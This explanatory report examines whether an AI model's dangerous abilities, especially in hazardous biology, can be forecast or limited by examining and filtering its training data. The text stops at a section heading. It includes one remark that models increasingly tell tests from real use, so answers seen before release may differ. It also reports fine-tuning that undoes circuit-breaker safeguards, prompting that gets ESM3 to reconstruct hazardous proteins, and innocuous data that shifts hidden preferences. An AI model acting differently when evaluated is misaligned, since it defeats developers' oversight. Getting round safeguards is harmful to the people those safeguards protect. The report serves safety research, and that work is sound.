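# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from training data

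## What the training-data assumption says and what it would let us predict

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to predict how a piece of text continues. This lets them answer questions, write software and do many other things that people do with words. Some of these abilities are dangerous. A model that explains virology to a student may also help somebody make a virus more harmful, and a model that repairs software may also help somebody break into it. Developers mostly look for dangerous abilities by testing a model after training it. Some researchers think a model can do only what its training data has prepared it to do. If this hypothesis, called the training-data bound, is true, people could forecast a model's dangerous abilities before training it by examining the training text.

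Before training its next model, a developer can count the virology papers in the text it has collected, list the hacking tutorials, and delete either. It would like to know whether the model will be dangerous before spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system now costs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If the training-data bound holds, searching the text should partly answer that question.

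Policy proposals already rely on this idea. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort biological data into five levels by the abilities they expect each type to give an AI model. The lowest level holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest holds measurements of how changes to potentially pandemic viruses make them spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. The proposal mainly concerns models that learn from genetic and protein sequences rather than from prose, but it depends on the same hypothesis that controlling the training data controls what a model can do.

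### How a corpus becomes a model

A model's corpus is the text or other data it first trains on. During pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, the model goes through the corpus and predicts what comes next. Each time a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network. The finished model relies on what it has retained in those weights and does not look anything up in the corpus.

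Post-training is all the training that follows. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed and penalises outputs that fail. People then use the model by giving it a prompt, which may be a one-line question or several hundred pages of documents.

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter for forecasting because the same weights can fail at a task under one prompt and succeed under another. A hazardous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm. Its practical importance depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. A model that recites a textbook from the public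 library may give very little uplift, even though it has a good deal of knowledge. Many developers have also announced capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they will apply stronger safeguards. So the developer with the unused corpus has something fairly exact to predict, namely whether the finished model will cross one of its thresholds.

### Three readings of the bound

People who say a model can only do what is in its data may mean different things, and what a forecaster can infer depends on which they mean.

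The strictest reading of the training-data assumption, the facts reading, is that a model can state only facts that its corpus contains. A forecaster who accepts it can list the facts that a dangerous project needs, search the corpus for each, and rule out the model's help with any that are missing. Deleting a fact from the corpus should also remove the model's ability to state it, provided the filter catches every paraphrase and translation. The reading is false if a model makes even one correct statement that appears in neither its corpus nor the prompt, and such statements are easy to find. When a model correctly multiplies two long numbers, it has very probably given an answer that nobody had written down before. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, AI systems solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, at the level of a human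 gold medallist.

The facts reading is more plausible for facts that nobody can derive, such as a stranger's date of birth or the result of an unpublished experiment. Some hazardous knowledge may be of this kind. Bloomfield and colleagues put laboratory measurements of viruses in their upper levels because living cells are so complex and noisy that it may not be possible to predict how a virus will behave from its genome alone.

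*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument for a limit of this kind. It argues that training text gives a model only the form of language, with no access to what the words mean. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, on this account, the model stitches together sequences of words according to how such sequences combined in its data. The paper was criticizing claims that models understand language and warning of harms such as the spread of bias. Its description allows for text that is both new and false, but someone who took it literally would expect new and correct technical advice only by luck. In a passing remark relevant to uplift, the paper also says that users might ask a model for "dangerous knowledge" (the example is tax avoidance), distrust the answer, and still use it as a clue to what the training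 data contains and what to search for next.

On a looser version of the assumption, the procedures reading, a model can apply only procedures that its corpus shows, but it can apply them to inputs that are not in the corpus. If the corpus shows how to multiply, for instance, the model can multiply pairs of numbers that never appear together there. A model that used a method no document demonstrates would refute this reading, though judging whether that has happened may require deciding whether a new combination of familiar methods counts as a new method. Absence from the corpus still means inability, but the forecaster has to show that a procedure is absent, which is much harder than showing that a fact is absent. Thousands of forum threads about unrelated machines may demonstrate the same way of tracking down a fault without sharing a keyword that a search could find.

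*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives some evidence that models use the two kinds of material differently. The study used influence functions, which estimate how strongly each training document pushed a model towards a given output. For factual questions, the models relied on specific and infrequent documents. For reasoning questions, they relied less on any single document, and documents that helped with one problem tended to help with others that applied the same procedure to different numbers. Filtering out the few documents that state a dangerous fact could therefore leave a model's knowledge of a dangerous procedure nearly intact, because harmless documents teach it too.

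Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, defends a narrower view than the procedures reading. He argues that language models do "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they rebuild likely answers from patterns in their data rather than work through a problem. The main evidence is a test with Blocks World, a toy domain in which a planner must stack blocks in a required order. GPT-4 produced correct plans about 30 percent of the time, but its score collapsed when Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the objects and actions. That change makes no difference to ordinary planning software, and it should not have affected a system that had learned the procedure. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, similarly argues that outputs which look like reasoning reflect statistical regularities and are not guaranteed to be logically consistent.

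The retrieval claim has since narrowed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. Kambhampati's group tested it, and in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) they restated the retrieval view as their own but called o1 "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) they credited it with abilities closer to deliberate reasoning. The claim now applies only to models without this kind of post-training, so it no longer covers the leading ones.

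A forecaster of harm also does not need to know whether a model retrieved a workable attack plan or reasoned its way to it, because the plan is equally dangerous either way. Kambhampati holds that fine-tuning a model on planning problems would only turn planning into retrieval, so success afterwards would not count as planning. That is a fair position in an argument about whether models reason, but it does not bear on how dangerous the plan is.

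Finally, under the quantity reading, skill at a task rises with the amount of relevant data. This reading permits the most ambitious forecast, because we could use a count of documents to predict how well a model does a task, not just whether it can do it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence for it. GPT-4 was asked to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It did much better with a shift of 13 than a shift of 2, though the two are equally simple. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text, because people use it in online forums to hide spoilers.

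How common the answer was mattered as well. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input amounts to maximising

P(input | output) × P(output).

If a model could decode the cipher perfectly, the left-hand factor alone would determine its answer, since only one sentence fits the coded message. When its decoding is uncertain, several sentences seem possible, and P(output) biases its answer towards the most common one.

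McCoy and colleagues conclude from this only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, and they expressly decline to say that models cannot do the hard ones. On this view, scarce data lowers the expected score without setting a ceiling. The follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), supports this. It found that o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9 percent. On the ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. A curve fitted to GPT-4 would have predicted which tasks were harder for o1. But it would have badly underestimated o1's accuracy on the rare ones, unless o1's undisclosed training data happened to contain many more examples of them.

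A forecaster can predict a model's level of ability from a count of its relevant training data only if the relation between data and skill stays the same from one model to the next. That assumption would be refuted if two models had the same relevant data but very different skill, or if more relevant data did not help. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) describes abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

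### Necessary data and sufficient data

If the developer in the opening example finds nothing on a subject in its search, it might conclude that the model will be safe on that subject. That inference is valid only if the data is necessary for the ability, meaning that no model acquires the ability without it. If the developer finds a great deal, it might conclude that the model will be dangerous, which is valid only if the data is sufficient, meaning that any model trained on it acquires the ability. Neither property implies the other. For example, one textbook may be enough to teach a subject, but removing it won't keep a model from learning the subject if other books in the data teach it equally well.

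If a model trained on some data has the ability, that supports the claim that the data is sufficient. To support the claim that the data is necessary, researchers have to train a model without it and then fail to find the ability despite trying hard to draw it out. Bloomfield and colleagues explicitly assume that a model needs sequences from human-infecting viruses to predict or generate such sequences accurately. They cite results in which leaving out viral data made two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, worse at tasks involving viruses. But a lower score is weaker evidence of necessity than an absent ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that testers who prompted ESM3 with fragments of known hazardous proteins could often get it to reconstruct the rest, even though viral data had been left out of its training.

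Bloomfield and colleagues also write that their framework will need revision if models can generalise far enough from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements it treats as most dangerous. Several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. Few statements of the training-data bound are as falsifiable as this one. A forecast has to list the relevant documents in advance, because anyone who waits to see what a model can do before deciding which documents were relevant will always find some in the corpus.

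Sufficiency also has problems. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) argues that a model can have the right rule available and still not use it outside its training domain. The paper also argues that wider coverage can hurt, because it may make a wrong rule easier to learn, which is a problem for the quantity reading too.

The difference between the two inferences is easy to lose in the mathematics. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that the distance between training data and test questions governs how well step-by-step reasoning works. They offer an inequality, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

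test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible error on a question, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how far the test questions differ from the training data, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The inequality gives an upper bound on error. When Δ is small and training went well, this bound implies that the model will do well, which supports inferring ability from the presence of relevant training data. A forecast of safety would need a lower bound guaranteeing that the model does badly when Δ is large, and the inequality doesn't provide one. Once Δ reaches 0.5, even the upper bound is uninformative because the right-hand side is at least B.

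The case for a floor has to come from experiments. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, using two operations: replacing each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and rotating the string by one position. The models saw three of the four possible ordered pairs of operations. They were right 100 percent of the time on those pairs and 0.01 percent of the time on the fourth. These models had seen almost nothing but the two operations, whereas a commercial model's training data contains an enormous variety of combinations, so the size of the drop may not carry over. The models also learned the fourth pair quickly when fine-tuned with a very small portion of the missing data, a ratio of 0.00015. If real models behave similarly, a filter that misses even a tiny part of the relevant data may achieve little.

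### From the corpus to harm in the world

Even a correct inference about the training data would cover only the first of several steps. The corpus shapes the weights, the weights and the prompt together produce answers, answers become actions when the model is part of a system with tools, and those actions have some effect in the world. A forecast of danger is correct only if the ability carries through every step, while a forecast of safety requires the stricter condition that no step supplies what the corpus lacked.

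A document in the training corpus may leave little trace in the model's weights. A model can also learn things that are missing from the corpus the developer searched. Post-training may use fine-tuning examples from outside that corpus, and in distillation a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model trained on virology papers, some of what it learned from them could reach a model whose own corpus contained no such papers.

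A model's answers depend on its prompt as well as its weights, because the prompt can supply a missing fact or a worked example. They also depend on how much time the model has to reason. Bengio and colleagues attribute particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science to letting models generate intermediate steps before they answer. The same researchers note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so the answers a developer sees before release may differ from those users get.

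A model is only one part of a system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with web access, filters and links to other software. If a system can search the web, its model's weights do not need to contain the information it can look up. Kambhampati, who doubts that language models can plan, recommends pairing them with a separate program that checks each proposed plan and sends back the faulty ones. The pair can deliver sound plans, which the model alone could not guarantee.

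Whether a working system leads to harm depends on the people using it, their materials and their skill, and a training corpus contains no information about these. Researchers study part of this with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Bengio and colleagues find that test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, so they are a poor substitute for these studies. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

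## Predicting abilities from the contents of a corpus

If the amount of relevant training data limits what a model can do, a developer could use a count of documents to predict a test score. The developer would choose a task and a way to score it, search the corpus for relevant documents, fit a curve relating the number of documents to the scores of existing models, and read the new model's predicted score off the curve. Researchers have mostly tried this on harmless trivia questions with short answers that a program can grade and search for in the corpus.

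### From a count to a score

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues carried out the first three steps on a large scale in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). One of their questions was which city the poet Dante was born in. To count the relevant documents, they used software that recognises the names of people, places and things to find documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

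The counting rule is crude because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. The researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions and found that a third contained enough to answer the question, while another 27 percent contained something relevant. Simpler rules did worse. A count of every document that mentions Dante also rises with accuracy, but mainly because famous names tend to appear together. Among questions where the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, that simpler count no longer predicted accuracy.

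The researchers then grouped the questions by document count and plotted the average accuracy of each group. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (another word for weights), answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. If we draw a straight line between those points, we get

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of relevant documents)

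where b is about 10 percentage points. A forecaster who found 1,000 relevant documents for a new question would therefore predict that BLOOM has about a 45 percent chance of getting it right.

People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that the curve does not arise simply because questions about rare facts are harder. The researchers also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, because the original model already did badly on them.

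For a safety forecast, the most important point on the curve is at zero documents, because a developer that has deleted a subject from its corpus wants to know how a model does without them. The study has no data there. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question for which they found no relevant documents, because a zero was probably a software error. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the developer would have to extend the curve past the data.

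The curve also depends on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which had 560 million parameters. The researchers extrapolated this trend for rare facts and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on them. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it assumes that developers would only enlarge BLOOM, and they have since changed both the data and the training methods.

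### Arithmetic and images

Frequency should matter less for a skill than for a fact. Someone who has learned to multiply can multiply by 23 as well as by 24, however often each number appears in print. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether this holds for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. They counted how often different numbers appear in the Pile and asked the model to multiply each one by the numbers from 1 to 50. GPT-J was more than 20 percentage points more accurate with 24 than with 23.

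The effect is summarised by the gap between the model's accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers and its accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 percent of multiplications right overall, with a gap of 78 points, and 88 percent of additions right, with a gap of 17 points. When converting decades into years, which only requires appending a zero, GPT-J reached 99.6 percent with eight examples and the gap disappeared.

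Even the "rare" numbers in this study appear millions of times in the Pile, so GPT-J did not fail for lack of exposure to them. A plausible explanation is that frequency matters most when a model has only half learned a procedure, and less once it has learned it well. The near-perfect scores of OpenAI's o1 on a rare acronym task fit this explanation. Razeghi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing in the decades task. They make no causal claim, and common numbers may be easier for other reasons, such as being round.

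In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured the same relation for images across 34 models that either match pictures to captions or generate pictures. They counted how often each of 4,029 concepts from 27 tests appeared in five training datasets. They counted a picture only if both its caption and image-recognition software indicated the concept. This mattered because in 5 to 36 percent of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the picture and the caption had no concept in common.

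Performance again rose linearly as the count grew exponentially. The relation held after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it also held for models trained on an entirely synthetic dataset. They then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, although the gap was smaller for the more capable models.

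When a model's score rises with the logarithm of the number of relevant documents, making the model safer by removing data can require removing most of those documents. If ten times as many documents add 10 points, halving the number of documents lowers the score by only about 3 points, since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3. A developer would have to remove 90 percent of the relevant documents to lower the score by 10 points.

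### Forecasts from open corpora since 2025

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had registered predictions of GPT-4's score on a programming test before training finished, but it gave few details of the method. In *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025), a team from Fudan University and ByteDance tried to use the corpus itself to predict scores on factual questions. "Closed-book" means the model has to answer from its weights alone. Because most open models come without full details of their training data, the team spent $560,000 training three models on 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It then tested all three on 12,468 facts, along with a smaller public model trained on part of the same data.

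The team's main improvement was to correct the count for how common each name is. It found that models recall the location of NVIDIA's headquarters more easily than Apple's, and its explanation is that the word "Apple" appears in so many other contexts. The correction uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells us about another:

I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log[P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

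Here P(s, o) is the share of paragraphs that contain both the subject and the answer, while P(s) and P(o) are the shares that contain each of them. The team took the logarithm of this quantity, which is zero if the subject and answer appear together only as often as chance predicts. They then rescaled the logarithm to lie between 0 and 1 and raised it to the power 1 + 1/Φ, where Φ is the model's size in billions of parameters. A fact with a rescaled value of 0.5 gets a final score of 0.32 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model and 0.47 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

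The simple count of shared paragraphs accounted for 68 to 75 percent of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model, and the final score accounted for 84 to 86 percent. This is a strong result, but the score predicts averages better than individual facts. The mean squared error was about 0.05, which is a typical miss of about 22 percentage points if accuracy runs from 0 to 1. These figures describe how well a line fits accuracies the team had already measured, so a developer forecasting an untrained model would have to use a line fitted to an earlier model.

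The formula may also be a poor guide to much larger models. As Φ grows, the exponent approaches 1, so the fact in the example can never score above 0.50, however large the model becomes. But Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts was still rising steadily at 176 billion parameters.

Other work suggests that the curve may not always be smooth. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that the amount a model learns from one part of its corpus can jump suddenly when the model passes a certain size, or when that part passes a certain share of the whole. A power law relates the model's size to how often a fact must appear before the model learns it. A small pilot model could therefore mislead a developer who uses it to test whether hazardous material in the corpus matters. The pilot might learn almost nothing from the material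 because it is below the threshold size, while the full-sized model learns most of it from the same mixture.

*NanoKnow* (2026) repeated the basic comparison on nanochat, a set of small models trained on FineWeb, an open corpus of web pages. It divided questions by whether their answers appear in FineWeb. Larger models answered more questions from memory. At every size, the models were more accurate on questions whose answers appear in the corpus, even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. So a document in the corpus may help a model use information in its prompt as well as recall it, though questions about well-covered subjects may simply be easier to answer.

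### Tracing answers back to documents

A count assumes that the forecaster already knows which documents matter. Influence functions offer a way to find out. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how its answer changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

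L(x) measures how badly the model predicts document x, and −∇L(x) is the direction in which training on x pushes the weights. The matrix H describes how steeply the model's total error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where a small movement would make the model much worse on the rest of its data. ∇f gives the effect of the remaining movement on f, the log-probability of the answer we want to explain. A score of 1 means the document raised this log-probability by 1.

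Laura Ruis and colleagues used this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which found that models draw on specific documents for facts and on a broader set for reasoning. They examined two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. Ranking the whole corpus for even one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents.

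They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For factual questions, they found the answer 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one, which had been given more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. The sample contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps, but in documents that had little influence. Documents that showed how to do the calculation had more influence. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that set out the method in code or mathematics.

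Ruis and colleagues could not rule out that the models relied on very rare documents that their sample missed. They think this is unlikely, partly because the same documents were influential for many questions that used the same procedure. They did not trace the effects of fine-tuning. Calculating slopes and short sums is also much simpler than the skills a dangerous project would need.

The influential documents illustrate why it is harder to count documents that teach a procedure than documents that state a fact. For the slope questions, one was JavaScript code that computes the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice problem about an angle. No obvious search term would find both. It is also unclear where to stop counting when many documents each help a little. The most influential documents differed between the two Cohere models. Of the 20 documents that the researchers identified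 as describing the slope method, 18 were among the smaller model's most influential documents and only 8 were among the larger model's.

Tracing also cannot forecast abilities by itself, because it needs the weights of a model that has already been trained and an answer to explain. It can still help with the next forecast by showing what kind of document to look for. In this study, pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common among the top documents for reasoning as chance would predict.

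### Predicting behaviour before fine-tuning

A newer method doesn't need search terms. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict side effects of fine-tuning that nobody could see by reading the data. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned on innocuous data, such as sequences of numbers, can pick up an unrelated preference, such as one for a particular animal. This is called subliminal learning.

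The method starts with a model that has finished pretraining but has not yet seen the new data. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that represents what it has read so far. The researchers run each new training example through the model, record the hidden state at the last token, and average these over all the examples. They then ask the model test questions while adding a multiple of that average to its internal activity:

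new activity = ordinary activity + α × average hidden state of the data

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the model then names pandas more often when asked for its favourite animal, the researchers predict that fine-tuning on the data would have the same effect. This method does not change the model's weights. With Qwen3-14B, a prediction took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

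The researchers tested the method on four datasets that people and language models had screened to remove any visible connection with the preference in question. The results for Qwen3-14B were mixed:

| Preference | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
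| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The method predicted a modest rise for Reagan, but the model came to name him almost every time. The method also got the direction of the change wrong for New York City. The alternatives, a keyword search and a GPT-4o review of the data, did worse in one sense because they found nothing.

Wang and colleagues also predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers after fine-tuning on harmless data. The rate started at 40.75 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions that never mentioned safety raised it to 44.85 percent, while the method had predicted 52.10 percent. The method correctly predicted a rise for all four datasets in this part of the study, though the actual rises were between 1 and 7 percentage points.

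The choice of α is a serious weakness. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a forecaster cannot know which value is best before seeing the outcome. With 32 examples from the Reagan data, raising α from 2 to 3 lowered the predicted rate from 21.4 percent to 3.2 percent, because too strong a push makes the model produce nonsense. The researchers also note that every example in their test datasets carried the hidden preference, and that a mixture with ordinary data would be harder to judge.

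This method needs a pretrained model, so a developer with an unused corpus cannot use it to forecast the results of pretraining. It also predicts what a model will prefer or be willing to say, rather than whether it will be able to do something hazardous. The method could still be useful to a developer that wants a warning about a fine-tuning dataset that takes little compute to produce, since the keyword search and GPT-4o gave no warning.

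### What a search of the corpus misses

Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training corpus, because few developers publish one. To include OpenAI's GPT-3 in their study, Kandpal and colleagues had to guess the number of relevant documents in its corpus by scaling up counts from a public one, and they put the results in an appendix with a warning. Such a guess may be reasonable for trivia, because when they ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public text corpora, the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Hazardous subjects could be different, because one developer may filter out material that another keeps or buys.

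Even with full access to the corpus, a search can fail because it looks for the wrong words. GPT-3's developers searched its corpus for sums written in standard forms, such as one number "plus" another, and found few. They took this as evidence that the model had not simply memorized the answers. Razeghi and colleagues argue that this check was too narrow, because in their own experiments the frequency of a single number was enough to predict accuracy. A search in English can also miss answers written in other languages. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to English questions in influential documents written in languages such as Spanish and Portuguese.

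A fact may also be spread over several documents. When Ruis and colleagues searched for the answer to (7 − 4) × 7, they counted it as present if one document contained 7 − 4 = 3 and another contained 3 × 7 = 21. A search that required everything to appear in one document would have missed it, and would also miss a hazardous fact that no document states but that a model could infer from several.

The best-known example of an ability that survived a filter is French translation in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe building its corpus from 8 million web documents and removing pages that were not in English. They were surprised that the model could still translate a little French. They then ran a language detector and found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte corpus, or 0.025 percent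 of the text. Researchers normally used roughly 500 times as much French to train translation systems without paired examples.

The corpus contained very little French, and what remained was inside English pages. Some of it came with a translation, which is about the most useful form it could take. One writer, for instance, quoted the phrase "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and gave the English in brackets. A forecaster who measured only the quantity of French would have missed these translations.

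GPT-2's French was poor, however. On BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one made by a person, it scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, which beat several systems built for the purpose but was far below the 33.5 of the best system trained without paired examples. Radford and colleagues attribute the better score to GPT-2's strong command of English, so part of its ability to translate French came from English text that a filter for French would not remove.

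Seven years later, Rathi and Radford (2026) revisited this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They conclude that a model can learn an ability from short runs of tokens inside documents about something else, and cite evidence that tokens within a single document vary greatly in their influence. Counting whole documents may therefore be too coarse, because a forecaster who classifies each document by its main subject will miss a hazardous paragraph in an otherwise harmless document.

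GPT-2 was not an unusual case. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found significant amounts of text in other languages in common English corpora. Even when this text made up less than 1 percent of a corpus, which is within the error rate of good language classifiers, it came to hundreds of millions of tokens. A model's performance in a language correlated strongly with the amount of that language in its corpus, which supports the quantity reading. People who expected these models to know only English had relied on the corpus's "English" label, and an accurate count of the text in each language would have corrected them.

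## Removing data to test the prediction

Researchers train matched models to find out what happens when the training data contains no documents on a subject, which a curve relating document counts to test scores does not show. The models have the same design and amount of training, but one is trained on the full corpus and the other on the same corpus with one subject removed. Researchers test both on the forget domain, the subject they want the model to be bad at, and on the retain domain, the subjects where they want its performance unchanged. If the training-data bound holds, the filtered model should fail in the forget domain and match the unfiltered one in the retain domain.

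Test results for a model trained on filtered data can be misleading. The model may do well because the filter missed some of the data it was meant to remove, or badly because the test failed to bring out an ability the model has. Researchers therefore also train the model further and measure how much training it takes to restore the ability.

Few groups can afford to remove data and retrain, because every comparison needs at least two pretraining runs. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI said that the cost keeps out most academic and nonprofit groups, and that the companies that could pay reveal little about their pretraining. Most public evidence therefore comes from models much smaller than the leading ones.

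### The compute ratio

Researchers can compare matched models by their test scores or by their loss, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, because each further reduction takes more computation than the last. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) convert this difference into a compute ratio, the share of the unfiltered model's training needed to reach the filtered model's loss.

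They measure the unfiltered model's loss on a subject about 100 times during training and fit a curve to the results:

loss = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants that they choose to fit the measurements. Solving for s gives the number of steps that corresponds to any loss:

s = (A / loss)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is the number of steps for the filtered model's final loss divided by the number for the unfiltered model's final loss.

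Suppose that A is 6, α is 0.1 and s₀ is zero, and that the unfiltered model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 6 × 10,000^(−0.1), or about 2.389. If the filtered model finishes with a loss of 2.494, the unfiltered model reached that loss after (6 / 2.494)^10, or about 6,500 steps. The compute ratio is 0.65, so a loss about 4 percent higher is equivalent to missing about a third of the training.

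In one experiment, Roland and colleagues trained small models on two million computer-written children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. One filtered model was trained on stories about alien encounters but none from the category about deadlines and time limits. Its compute ratio was 0.99 on the alien stories and 0.65 on the deadline stories. It had probably learned most of what it needed to predict a deadline story, such as ordinary grammar and vocabulary, from the other topics.

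The missing knowledge is easier to see in the models' stories. The researchers gave several models the opening of a story in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring sound outside his home before dawn. The unfiltered model continued with a spaceship and a green alien. A model trained without alien stories could still write a story, but it wrote about a little robot that jumps out of a broom.

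### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the most direct public test of the prediction on hazardous knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To filter the training data, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons, and discarded every training document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

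The researchers compared two filters on the last 50 billion tokens, which contained a higher share of scientific and instructional text. The strong filter again discarded every document that matched the list, 9.36 percent of the total. The weak filter passed the matching documents to a second program, which assessed their content and discarded about half of them. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the project, the weak filter was more effective, so discarding more text does not necessarily remove more of the ability.

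The researchers tested the models closed-book on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. To limit guessing from the wording of the options, they also used a version where the model never sees the options together. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance level. They showed no apparent loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. These results are what the bound predicts, although the models could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it.

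They also checked whether the knowledge was still in the weights but hidden. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text, to an unfiltered model. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking, so the knowledge had still been in that model's weights. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. These results are good evidence that the filter prevented the models from learning the material.

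However, the documents that supplied the filter's list of terms came from the makers of WMDP, so the researchers removed the kind of text that the test covers. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak, because they trained it only until it answered about half of the public WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the same filter would affect a model that can answer nearly all of them.

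The researchers also added documents containing false information about hazardous biology, expecting this to make the models even worse, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a rising score does not always mean that a model has learned correct facts.

### A drop of 2.9 points or a third

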